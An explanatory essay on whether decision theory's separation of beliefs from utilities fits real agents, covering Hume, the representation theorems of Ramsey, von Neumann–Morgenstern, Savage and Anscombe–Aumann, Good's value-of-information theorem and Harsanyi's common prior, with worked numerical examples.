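# The separation of beliefs and utilities in decision theory, and whether it fits real agents

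## What it means to separate beliefs from utilities

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or should choose, when they are uncertain what their actions will lead to. Its standard form, which was developed between the 1920s and the 1950s and is still used in economics, statistics and philosophy, describes an agent with two sets of numbers. The agent's beliefs, or credences, are numbers from 0 to 1 that represent how probable the agent thinks each possible state of the world is. The agent's utilities represent how much it wants each possible result for its own sake. The theory doesn't require any relation between the two sets. Two people who agree on every question of fact may want opposite things, and people who want the same things may disagree about how likely they are to get them.

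People and animals, however, acquire their beliefs and desires together, through the same evolutionary history and upbringing. It is an open question whether a theory that separates the two fits such agents, and much of the answer depends on what "separate" means.

### An animal and two patches of food

An animal must spend the season at one of two feeding grounds. Patch A yields 10 units of food if the season is wet and nothing if it is dry. Patch B yields 6 units either way. In decision theory, going to A and going to B are the acts, the things the agent can do. Wet and dry are the states, the ways the world might be, which the agent does not control and is uncertain about. An outcome is the result of an act and a state together.

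| | Wet season | Dry season |
|---|---|---|
| Go to patch A | 10 units | 0 units |
| Go to patch B | 6 units | 6 units |

The American statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms for rational choice appeared in 1954, built his theory on this division. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, it gives each attitude its own objects: the agent has desires about outcomes and beliefs about states. The two meet only in the formula for expected utility, which is a sum over the possible states:

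EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state)

Suppose the animal gives a wet season a probability of 0.5 and its utility equals the units of food. Then A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and B has an expected utility of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6. An animal that maximises expected utility goes to B.

If the probability of a wet season rises to 0.7 and nothing else changes, A is worth 7, B is still worth 6, and the animal goes to A. At a probability of 0.6, A and B are worth the same. The animal's choice can also change if the probability stays at 0.5 and the utilities change. Suppose the animal will starve on anything less than 8 units and wants only to survive, so that 8 units or more have a utility of 1 and anything less has a utility of 0. A is then worth 0.5 and B is worth nothing, since 6 units are not enough, so the animal again goes to A. A modeller can change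 the probabilities and utilities separately, as in these two cases, or together, and the formula still yields a ranking whatever their values.

Multiplying every utility by 4 and then adding 1 gives A a score of 21 and B a score of 25, so B is still the better choice. The zero point and the unit of utility are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. The starving animal's utilities are a real change because the spacing between the outcomes is different. Six units used to lie more than halfway up the scale from 0 to 10, and now they lie at the bottom.

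Evidence enters through Bayesian updating, in which the new probability of a state is its old probability conditional on what the agent has learned:

P_new(wet) = P(wet | cloud) = P(cloud | wet) × P(wet) / P(cloud)

If early cloud comes before 70% of wet seasons and 30% of dry ones, an animal that initially gave a wet season a probability of 0.5 should raise it to 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7 after seeing cloud. Bayes's rule revises the animal's probabilities, P, and leaves its utilities, U, unchanged. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage*, the standard rational agent of economics maximises subjective expected utility and consistently revises its beliefs by Bayes's rule.

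In everyday speech, the animal "wants" to go to patch A more after seeing the cloud. The expected utility of going there has risen from 5 to 7, but the utility of 10 units of food is still 10. In many cases where a belief seems to change a desire, the agent likewise wants a means more because it now thinks the means is more likely to work.

### Four claims under one name

Someone who remarks that decision theory separates beliefs from utilities could have any of these claims in mind:

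- *Free combination*: an agent can pair any beliefs with any utilities without irrationality.
- *Identifiability*: an agent's choices fix its beliefs and its utilities separately.
- *Separate mechanisms*: an agent stores and processes its beliefs and its utilities in distinct parts.
- *Independent change*: beliefs can arise and change without altering utilities, and the reverse.

Free combination concerns rationality at a single moment. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, gives it some formal support. She proposes that the consistency expected utility theorists ask for combines three kinds: consistency among desires, consistency among beliefs, and consistency in how the two connect to preferences. An argument that preferences should be transitive (whoever prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z) need not mention probability. Some weaker sets of axioms also yield a probability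 function without the usual utilities, or utilities without a probability function. This shows that no rule of consistency links what the animal thinks about rain to what it wants, but it does not show that every pairing is reasonable in a fuller sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory a minimal account of rationality, one that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs the evidence supports. So a critic of free combination has to argue that rationality involves more than consistency, since the formula itself contains no contradiction.

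Identifiability concerns what an observer can work out. Someone who sees the animal switch from B to A cannot tell whether it now expects rain or now needs 8 units to live. It would help to offer the animal a further choice, between A and a new patch C that yields 10 units in a dry season and nothing in a wet one. The prize is the same at both, so the starving animal that rates wet and dry equally likely has no preference, while an animal that puts rain at 0.7 chooses A whatever it wants food for. But the test works only if 10 units are worth as much in one season as in the other. Where nothing else grows in a drought, an animal might choose C because food matters more then, rather than because it expects a drought. Savage had to assume that such cases do not arise in order to infer beliefs from preferences.

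The usual account in cognitive science gives beliefs and utilities separate mechanisms. A rat that presses a lever for food, for example, needs one association between pressing and food and another between food and value. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, the psychologists Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) defend this division by what philosophers call direction of fit. It is good for an agent when its belief-like states change to match the world, and when the world changes to match its desire-like states. They argue that one state cannot easily do both jobs, because a person reaching for a mug has to register that her hand is still at her side while wanting it to be on the mug. Some neuroscientists reject the division and explain behaviour with predictions alone.

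An animal could also manage while storing much less than the rat does, keeping only a running average of how well it did at each patch. Over many seasons, half of them wet, it averages about 5 at A and about 6 at B, so it goes to B, as the formula recommends. Yet it stores no probability of rain and no utility of food, only their product. When cloud appears, it has no estimate of rain to revise, so it would still choose B unless it had kept a separate average for cloudy years.

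Independent change means that, over an agent's history, whatever changes its beliefs does not also change its utilities, and vice versa. Clouds should change only the animal's estimate of rain, and hunger only its appetite. An animal that grew more confident of rain because it needed rain would be a counterexample. So would an animal that spent years learning its way around patch A and came to want A's food for its own sake, even when patch B offered as much.

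An objection to one of these four claims may not affect the others, so whether the separation fits real agents has to be asked of each claim. An animal's brain may store beliefs and utilities separately even though no series of choices would let an observer tell them apart. In that case, the claim of separate mechanisms holds but identifiability fails. The animal with the running averages has no separate mechanisms, but that is no reason to think a creature with unusual wants and accurate beliefs would be irrational. If natural selection shaped knowledge and values together, as some critics of the separation hold, that would explain why certain pairings are rare without making them incoherent. The claims are still related, because if an agent stores only a product, nothing inside it corresponds to a change in one factor alone. An objection to separate mechanisms is therefore often an objection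 to independent change too.

### Reason and passion

The idea is much older than the formula. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason discovers how ideas relate and what causes what, but the impulse to act comes from passion, which for Hume included desires as well as emotions. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and the arithmetic alone would never get him to market. "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", Hume wrote. His argument was that a belief can be false because it represents something and may misrepresent it. Passions such as anger and thirst represent nothing, so they cannot be false, and reason has no grounds to condemn them. Hume accepted that a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his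 finger scratched makes no error of reasoning. He therefore let any beliefs combine with any desires, though he didn't assign numbers to either. Scholars still disagree about how to interpret the argument and whether it is sound, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports. Decision theorists who call their theory Humean have this passage in mind, but they also require agents to have consistent probabilities, and desires regular enough to be represented by numbers.

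Hume gives less certain support to the claim that beliefs and utilities can change independently. He granted that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, though he blamed the belief. In his example, he wants a fruit because he believes it is delicious, and he stops wanting it once convinced that it is not. In his psychology, beliefs therefore do produce and remove desires. A decision theorist would describe the case much like that of the animal that saw the cloud: the utility of the delicious taste stayed the same, and the expected utility of eating this particular fruit fell. This description works if the agent has an underlying desire that stays fixed. Whether real agents always have one is an empirical question, which cannot be settled by arguing about whether desires copy anything or can be true.

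### Norm, description and mechanism

People may use the expected utility formula to give advice, to predict choices, or to describe what goes on inside the agent. Evidence against one use need not count against the others.

Taken as a norm, the formula specifies how an agent should rank acts, given its beliefs and utilities. If the animal in the first example goes to A, it has chosen badly given its own probability of 0.5 and its utilities in units of food. This mistake is no more evidence against the norm than an error in addition is evidence against arithmetic.

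As a description, the formula has to predict what agents do, and it often fails. The French economist Maurice Allais raised the best-known difficulty in 1953. When people can have either $1 million for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, many take the certain million. When the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the same people take the second. No utilities fit both choices. With the utility of nothing set at 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million), and the second implies the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which 17 of 29 subjects showed this pattern, and reports that researchers no longer generally regard the formula as descriptively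 adequate.

Allais's subjects violate the rule for combining probabilities with utilities, which is less of a problem for the separation than it seems. Buchak observes that the alternatives to expected utility theory proposed by psychologists and economists generally still have one function in the role of probability and another in the role of utility. They put different constraints on the two functions or combine them in some other way.

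Many defenders of the norm have held that such findings are irrelevant to it. The statistician Glenn Shafer disagreed in *Savage Revisited* (1986), arguing that Savage's case for the norm relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. If he is right, evidence about how people actually choose can weaken at least some arguments for the norm.

The formula might also predict an agent's choices perfectly and still misdescribe the agent. On the cautious reading, the agent only chooses *as if* it combined probabilities and utilities. On the bolder reading, it really has degrees of belief and strengths of desire, and these determine what it does. The animal with the running averages fits the cautious reading as long as nothing changes, but it never fits the bolder one.

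Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers usually take credences and utilities to be psychologically real, while economists usually take them only to represent preferences. He argues that the philosophers' reading is better for description but that norms require the economists' reading. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, moves closer to the economists, arguing that even someone who wants to explain choices by ordinary talk of beliefs and desires should read the preferences in the models behaviourally. The disagreement matters most for the claim that beliefs and utilities have separate mechanisms. An economist who uses utilities only to represent choices can still ask whether just one set of credences and utilities fits those choices, which is the question of identifiability, but this makes no claim about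 how the brain is organised. To find out whether people and animals hold their beliefs separately from their desires, a researcher has to treat credences and utilities as psychologically real and needs evidence beyond a good fit to choices.

Working out what someone believes and wants from what she prefers is a practice that Buchak calls interpretive, and it falls between prediction and psychology. For example, a woman usually takes an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%, but one day she leaves it at home although she is almost sure it will rain. An interpreter finds the coherent set of preferences closest to her actual ones, infers her beliefs and desires from that set, and attributes the exception to carelessness rather than to a new liking for getting wet. The method tolerates occasional lapses like this, but it fails if a person's apparent beliefs and desires shift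 with the wording of the options, because the interpreter then has no stable pair to recover.

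## How Ramsey and Savage derived both from choices, 1926 to 1963

The animal's switch from patch B to patch A could come from a new belief or a new need, and human choices are just as ambiguous. A woman who refuses to sell for £40 a ticket that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow may be confident of rain, or she may have a use for £100 that £40 would not serve. Bradley (2004) describes this in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* as the problem of determining belief and desire simultaneously. Between 1926 and 1963, several authors found patterns of choice that let an observer infer both, provided the agent's preferences are regular enough. Their results are representation theorems, which state that if preferences obey certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities for which ranking the options by expected utility gives the same order as the preferences.

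### Measuring desire with a coin

The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey found the earliest solution in *Truth and Probability* (1926). He wanted to treat probability as a logic of partial belief, so he needed to know what it means to believe something to degree two-thirds. He measured a belief by how far a person would act on it, not by how strongly they felt it, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. The traditional method was to propose a bet and find the lowest odds the person would accept. Ramsey thought this sound but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, some people enjoy betting and others dislike it, and the offer may itself change the person's opinion.

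An observer who already knew the person's utilities would have little trouble. In Ramsey's example, a traveller at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is right, then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The more confident he is, the less far he will walk to check. Let r be the value of reaching the right place, w the value of reaching the wrong one, and f(d) the cost of walking d yards. If d is the furthest he would go, his degree of belief that he is on the right road is

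p = 1 − f(d) / (r − w)

If the right destination is worth 10 more to the traveller than the wrong one, and he would accept a walk with a disutility of at most 2, then p is 0.8. But to use the formula, Ramsey first had to measure r, w and f(d) without assuming that he knew any of the traveller's beliefs.

Ramsey began with propositions that he called ethically neutral. A proposition is ethically neutral for a person if she values equally any two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true. The word "ethically" has nothing to do with morality here. For most people, whether a coin lands heads is ethically neutral, but a football fan cares whether her team wins. If she bets on her team and it wins, she gets both the money and the pleasure of victory, so her willingness to bet is a poor guide to her confidence.

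Now offer the woman with the rain ticket two bets on a coin. One pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails, and the other pays nothing on heads and £100 on tails. Suppose she prefers £100 to nothing but has no preference between the bets. If b is her degree of belief in heads, the two expected utilities must be equal:

b × U(£100) + (1 − b) × U(£0) = b × U(£0) + (1 − b) × U(£100)

This rearranges to (2b − 1) × [U(£100) − U(£0)] = 0. She prefers £100, so the term in square brackets is not zero, and b must be 1/2. The observer has found one of her beliefs knowing only which prize she prefers.

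The observer can then use the coin to measure her utilities. He sets the utility of nothing at 0 and that of £100 at 10. If she is indifferent between £30 for certain and a toss of the coin for £100 or nothing, £30 has a utility of 5. If she is indifferent between £55 for certain and a toss for £100 or £30, £55 has a utility of 7.5. He can keep halving the intervals until the scale is as fine as he likes. Suppose the scale puts £38 at 6. Ramsey's own definition is more general and compares intervals directly. The step from β up to α equals the step from δ up to γ if the agent is indifferent between "α on heads, δ on tails" and "β on heads, γ on tails".

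Her belief about rain comes last. Assume for now that she does not care about the weather for its own sake, and that she is indifferent between £38 for certain and the ticket that pays £100 if it rains. Then

P(rain) = [U(£38) − U(£0)] / [U(£100) − U(£0)] = (6 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.6

An observer who divided £38 by £100 would have put her belief at 0.38. The difference arises because each extra pound is worth less to her than the last, an effect the coin bets had already measured.

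If she does mind getting wet, the observer must use prizes such as "£100 on a wet day" and "nothing on a dry day", each with its own place on the scale. Ramsey allowed for this, but he then had to assume that at every level of value there is one world where it rains and another where it does not. According to Bradley, that assumption is inconsistent with the rest of the framework. He repairs it by replacing complete worlds with propositions and assuming that any possibility, however good or bad on average, would be exactly as welcome as any other under some further conditions. He also notes that nothing is neutral in every respect, since anyone who holds a ticket on heads cares how the coin lands, but the procedure needs only propositions that make no difference to how much the agent wants other things to be true.

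Ramsey derived the laws of probability from his definitions and axioms, for instance that a person's degrees of belief in rain and in no rain add up to 1. He only sketched much of the mathematics, because he thought finishing it would be like calculating a result to seven decimal places when it was valid only to two.

Every step assumes that the woman maximises expected utility, which may look circular. Bradley replies that measuring anything requires some theory of it, and that Ramsey was trying to measure belief, not to justify the theory of choice he used. Ramsey himself considered that theory a useful approximation that was known to be false, like Newtonian mechanics. He also said that his measure fails if the ratio in the last formula changes with the prizes the observer uses, because the agent then has no such degree of belief. The procedure therefore separates belief from desire only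 in people who already combine the two by maximising expected utility.

### Utility from known chances

In their 1944 book on game theory, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern measured utility using lotteries with known probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the woman's utility for £38 is the chance of winning £100 that she finds exactly as good as £38 for certain. If that chance is 0.6, her utility for £38 is 0.6. They proved that such numbers exist whenever preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions. The agent must rank all lotteries consistently. If she ranks one lottery between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good to her as the one in between. And if she prefers one lottery to another, she must still prefer it when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. The resulting utilities are unique except for the choice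 of zero and unit.

This theorem derives the agent's utilities from choices, but not the agent's beliefs, because the probabilities are given in the description of the lottery and are the same for everyone. That is reasonable for roulette, but a farmer is not given the probability of a wet summer. Ramsey had used a coin to measure utility without being given a probability, because he inferred the woman's belief in heads from her indifference between two bets.

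### Savage's states and outcomes

Savage's 1954 theory derives both probabilities and utilities, and takes no probabilities as given. *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), the second edition, illustrates the theory with an omelette. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The states are that the sixth egg is good or rotten, and the outcomes include a six-egg omelette and five ruined eggs. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, Savage would divide the two states into four. Outcomes, which Savage also calls states of the person, can include anything the cook cares about.

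An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state, and Savage assumes that the agent has preferences among acts. He states seven postulates for these preferences. P1 requires a consistent ranking. P2, which formalises what he calls the sure-thing principle, requires that the choice between two acts depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ. His example is a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would, so he buys it without knowing. The Allais choices violate P2. P5 excludes an agent who is indifferent to everything. P6 requires that the states can be divided into parts so small, for instance by the results of a long series of coin tosses, that changing the outcome in any one part reverses no preference. P7 deals with acts that have infinitely many possible outcomes.

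Together with P3 and P4, these yield the theorem. Gaifman and Liu (2017) summarise it in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*: preferences that satisfy the postulates determine a probability distribution over the states and a utility for each consequence, and the agent ranks acts by expected utility. The probability distribution is unique, and the utilities are again unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

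Savage's proof derives beliefs first and then utilities, the reverse of Ramsey's order. If the agent would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, Savage takes the first to be more probable for her. To assign a probability to rain, he divides the states into n events that are as nearly equal in probability as possible and counts how many of them together are as probable as rain. If it takes about 600 out of 1,000, the probability is about 0.6, and the estimate approaches the exact value as n grows. Once every event has a probability, the agent's acts can be treated as lotteries, and Savage uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof to find the utilities.

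### The two postulates that do the separating

P3 requires that the agent prefer one outcome to another given an event exactly when she prefers it in general. This applies to every event except "null" ones, which she treats as virtually impossible. News about the state of the world may change which act she wants, but it must not change her preferences between outcomes. Without P3, it would make no sense to speak of how good an outcome is without naming the state in which she gets it.

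Suppose an agent would rather win a prize if event A happens than win the same prize if event B happens. P4 requires that she still choose A when the prize is replaced by any other, so long as winning it is better than not winning. Savage imagines a man holding a brown egg and a white egg, who will receive a dollar if the egg he names turns out to be good. If he names the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one. The experimenters will exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens, so the man, like someone betting on Ramsey's ethically neutral coin, has no stake in the outcome apart from the prize.

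According to P4, the man should name the same egg whether the prize is a penny or a dollar. Savage concedes that a real person might not, because he might think harder for a dollar, but sets this aside by pretending that thinking takes no effort. He also notes that his definition does not allow for optimism or pessimism in judgements of probability.

P3 does not imply P4. Suppose a woman thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and her utilities for three prizes vary with the weather as follows.

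| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| A day out | 5 | 6 |
| An umbrella | 4 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

She ranks the day out above the umbrella and the umbrella above nothing in either kind of weather, as P3 requires. But if the prize is the umbrella, she prefers to bet on rain, for an expected utility of 2 against 0.5. If the prize is the day out, she prefers to bet on dry weather, for 3 against 2.5. An observer who inferred her beliefs from the umbrella bets would conclude that she thinks rain is more likely, while one who used the day-out bets would conclude that she thinks dry weather is. P4 rules out such preferences. Neither postulate rules out someone who values every prize twice as much in one state, so choices still don't fully identify beliefs, a problem that economists and statisticians later examined.

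Savage knew that P3 seems to fail in ordinary cases. A man going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket but not both. He prefers the bathing suit, but he would prefer the racket if he learned that the picnic would not be near water. If owning the suit and owning the racket are outcomes, news about the state has reversed his preference between them. Savage replied that they are acts, not outcomes. The outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while everyone else swims. Nothing the man learns about the location would make him prefer sitting on that beach to swimming with friends.

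This device works whenever the description of an outcome can include whatever matters about the state, but it makes outcomes harder to compare. Savage compares two outcomes by comparing two constant acts, each of which gives one of those outcomes in every state. The more fully an outcome is described, the harder it is to find a constant act that yields it. A constant act for "a refreshing swim with friends" would have to provide the swim even if the picnic is on a dry hillside, and the man has no such option. The theory then depends on his preferences among impossible acts. If the outcomes are instead described coarsely, as they are when people shop for a picnic, his preferences may violate P3.

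Savage defends P3 on the supposition that one carries the analysis "to its limit". But he also says in the same book that nobody could plan even a picnic by considering every policy and every state in full detail, and that people have to work with simplified "small worlds". The outcomes in a small world may well leave out some of what matters about the state. And if any apparent violation of P3 can be blamed on too coarse a description, P3 yields no predictions until someone has fixed the descriptions independently of the choices.

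### Roulette wheels and horse races

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann made the derivation much shorter by bringing back known probabilities. In their model, an act assigns to each state a lottery with known chances. For example, a ticket might entitle its holder to one spin of a roulette wheel if a certain horse wins and a different spin if it loses. Utilities come from preferences among the lotteries, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern. To find the woman's belief about rain, the observer looks for the chance of winning £100 on the wheel that she finds exactly as good as getting £100 if it rains. If that chance is 0.6, her degree of belief in rain is 0.6.

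A single condition now replaces P3 and P4. The agent must rank the lotteries the same way in every state that she doesn't treat as impossible. The woman with the umbrella violates this condition too. In the rain she prefers the umbrella (utility 4) to an even chance of the day out (2.5), but in dry weather she prefers the chance (3) to the umbrella (1). The MIT notes nevertheless call Savage's analysis deeper. Anscombe and Aumann's agent has to accept some probabilities as given before anyone can measure the rest, while Savage derives them all from preferences.

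### Whether the numbers describe a mind

The theorems support only the cautious reading of the formula, that someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if she had one P and one U. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that a cash machine can be represented as a tireless bank clerk without being one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now believes that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and utilities. A critic may be right that such a mind is impossible because beliefs and desires are simply whatever produces preferences,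 but the theorem does not prove this.

One could connect the theorem to real people by claiming, as an empirical matter, that its numbers match their actual beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against this. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. A special pleasure in large percentage discounts could explain this, but if every habit and impulse counts as part of utility, the claim that people maximise it has little content left. A more cautious claim would cover only people whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but nobody has met such people, so there is no evidence about how they would think. They might combine beliefs and utilities by some other rule, or have only a very long list of preferences.

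Alternatively, one could define belief and utility as the numbers the theorem derives from a person's choices. Then people who violate the axioms, which seems to be nearly everyone, have no beliefs or utilities. Advising the rest to maximise expected utility is pointless, because they do so by definition.

The same gap affects the use of the theorems to argue that, because preferences ought to obey the axioms, beliefs ought to be probabilities. In *Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision Making*, published soon after Savage's book, Patrick Suppes doubted that postulates strong enough to yield both measures could all be unequivocally rational by intuitive standards. Even if they are, a person can obey every axiom while acting against his own desires. In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, the option with the highest expected utility for Jones is to drink the fine whisky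 in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. He still obeys every axiom if the rest of his preferences fit those of some possible puritan.

The philosopher David Christensen, who examines the link between belief and preference in works including *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001), tried to close this gap with a further norm. As Meacham and Weisberg report it, anyone who thinks B more probable than A ought to prefer a prize that depends on B to the same prize depending on A. Under this norm, a person's beliefs can still differ from the numbers in the theorem, but it is irrational if they do.

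Meacham and Weisberg reply that many sets of numbers that are not probabilities satisfy this norm equally well. One such set replaces each probability p below 1 with the score 1/(1 − p) − 2. The woman's 0.6 for rain becomes 0.5, and her 0.4 for no rain becomes about −0.33. The scores rank events in the same order as the probabilities, but they can be negative, and her scores for rain and no rain do not add up to 1. If she weights her utilities by 1 − 1/(score + 2), she makes the same choices as before. The theorem guarantees a unique function only among probability functions, and only if the agent combines that function with utilities by expectation.

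Lyle Zynda discussed such alternatives in 2000 and concluded that only what they have in common is real. On this view, it is a fact that the woman thinks rain more likely than not, but not that she believes it to degree 0.6. Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves no room for someone to think one thing *much* more likely than another, or for one person to be more confident of rain than another person is. The order of people's beliefs alone would also not explain why they hesitate longer when choosing between two bets if the events seem almost equally likely.

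It is also possible that the 0.6 and the 0.5 describe the same state of mind on different scales, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. Edward Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes a test for when two representations of an agent are only different ways of saying the same thing. Even if the scores and the probabilities pass such a test, the woman with the long list of preferences has no separate belief for either scale to measure.

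Bradley's reading of Ramsey is easier to defend because it requires less of the theorem. If there is already good reason to think that someone has degrees of belief and strengths of desire, and that she combines them by expectation, the coin and the rain ticket can be used to measure them. The procedure cannot supply that reason, because it assumes from the first step that she combines them this way.

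## What the separation made easier for modellers, 1950s onward

The theorems of Ramsey and Savage leave open whether anybody really has a separate P and U. Economists, statisticians and engineers adopted the pair anyway, largely because they could then change one while holding the other fixed.

### What information is worth

Suppose the animal with the two feeding grounds could find out, before setting off, whether the season will be wet. It would go to patch A in a wet season and patch B in a dry one. It thinks the two seasons are equally likely, so it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 units of food. Without the information, it can expect at most 6, from patch B. Knowing the season is therefore worth 2 units of food.

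Suppose the modeller now doubles the utility of the food at A and changes nothing else, so the probability of rain is still 0.5. Without information, A is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10, so the animal goes there. With information it can expect 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 6 = 13, so the information is worth 3.

Real evidence is usually less conclusive. In the original example, early cloud comes before 70% of wet seasons and 30% of dry ones, so cloud and clear sky are equally likely. With A's food back at 10, the table splits each patch's expected utility into the parts from cloudy and clear years.

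| | Cloud | Clear sky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to patch A | 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 | 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 | 5 |
| Go to patch B | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 6 |

An animal that chooses before looking at the sky has to pick a whole row, and the better row totals 6. An animal that looks first can pick the better entry in each column, which gives 3.5 + 3 = 6.5, so looking is worth 0.5.

Picking the best entry in every column can never give less than picking the best row, whatever numbers are in the table. This is the core of a theorem that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. If an observation costs nothing, an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes's rule expects to do at least as well by observing before it chooses. It expects to do strictly better unless some one act would be among the best whatever it observed. In symbols, with acts j, states i and possible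 observations k,

Σ_k max_j Σ_i P(i) P(k | i) U(j, i) ≥ max_j Σ_k Σ_i P(i) P(k | i) U(j, i)

Doubling the utility of A's food changes the entries for A to 7 and 3, so A is better under cloud and ties with B under a clear sky. The animal may as well go to A without looking up, so seeing the sky is worth nothing. This change in utility raises the value of perfect information from 2 to 3 but cuts the value of this evidence from 0.5 to zero. It would be hard to see why without a fixed P to calculate from.

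Good was trying to explain why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, quotes an example from the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who gave a related argument in 1931. A card drawn from a full pack has a 3/13 chance of being a jack, queen or king. If the card has a mark on its back, and a fifth of marked cards are court cards, the chance is 1/5. Each figure is correct relative to its evidence. Good's answer is that the probability based on more evidence leads to choices that are better by the agent's own utilities. Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in two unpublished pages in the 1920s, and Savage proved one in his 1954 book.

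Skyrms sets out the theorem's conditions in *The Value of Knowledge*. Making the observation must not affect the state or the acts available afterwards. Costello breaks this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he lights a match to check that it is dry, which uses up the match. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes's rule and then choose the best act. Someone who expects to draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence, or to draw the right one and then pick the worst option, may do better not to look. The theorem holds in Savage's kind of theory but fails in Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, where an act can be favoured merely because it is evidence of something good.

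The theorem is appealing partly because an agent free to ignore what it learns seems to have nothing to lose. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) examines agents that have a range of probabilities instead of one and judge each plan by its lowest expected value within that range. Free information can have negative value for these agents if they are forced to act on it, but not if they may also choose the same act whatever they learn.

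The proof also uses the same utilities before and after the observation. If a reader learns the ending of a detective novel and enjoys the book less, a modeller can count the lost suspense as a reduction in utility. But if learning changed what the reader wanted, the theorem would not determine whether to judge her later choice by her old utilities or her new ones. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, observe that guarantees like Good's assume settled values, and prove a similar result for agents who are still working out their values. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

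Suppose the arborist values "a share of the orange" at 5. On reflection, she values a share with the seeds at 9 and a share with only the rind at 1. The average is still 5, but she can now ask for the seeds. London and Mohseni assume that an agent's present valuation of an option equals the valuation she expects to have after reflection, much as Good's agent does not expect evidence to move her beliefs in any particular direction. They model changes that make existing commitments more precise, and set aside experiences that replace one set of preferences with another, where independent change would be most doubtful.

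### Disagreement in games

In a game, each player's best choice depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they want and believe. Suppose two companies compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The first needs a belief about the second's costs, then a belief about what the second believes about the first's costs, then a belief about what the second thinks the first believes, and so on without end. The economist John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought this regress was the main reason game theory had made so little progress with such cases.

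He replaced the regress with a lottery. Before play begins, chance assigns each player a "type", which fixes both the player's payoffs and the player's information about the others. Everyone knows the probabilities in the lottery, but each player sees only their own type. Suppose both companies have low costs with probability 0.4, both have high costs with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1. A company that learns its own costs are low concludes that its rival's costs are low with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If its own costs are high, that probability is 0.2. An analyst who knows the lottery but neither company's costs would put the probability that the rival's costs are low at 0.5.

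The analyst and the low-cost company started from the same four numbers, and they disagree, 0.5 against 0.8, only because they have different information. Economists call the shared starting point a common prior. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* calls the view behind it the "Harsanyi doctrine" and describes it as the position that people are "created equal" in their probabilities until they receive different information. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, recommended models with a common prior unless there was some special reason against it, though he also showed how to extend his theory to players without one.

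The common prior assumption needs the separation, because it makes no sense to hold beliefs in common while tastes differ unless the two can be told apart. It also goes well beyond the separation, since Savage's theory lets each person have their own probabilities as well as their own utilities. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accepted personal utilities but in practice resisted personal probabilities. One practical attraction of common priors is that they restrict the model, which would fit almost any behaviour if both probabilities and utilities could vary freely from person to person. If the economist fixes tastes and priors, a change in behaviour has to come from new information. That is a good reason to build models this way, but not a reason to think that two people who had seen exactly the same evidence would agree.

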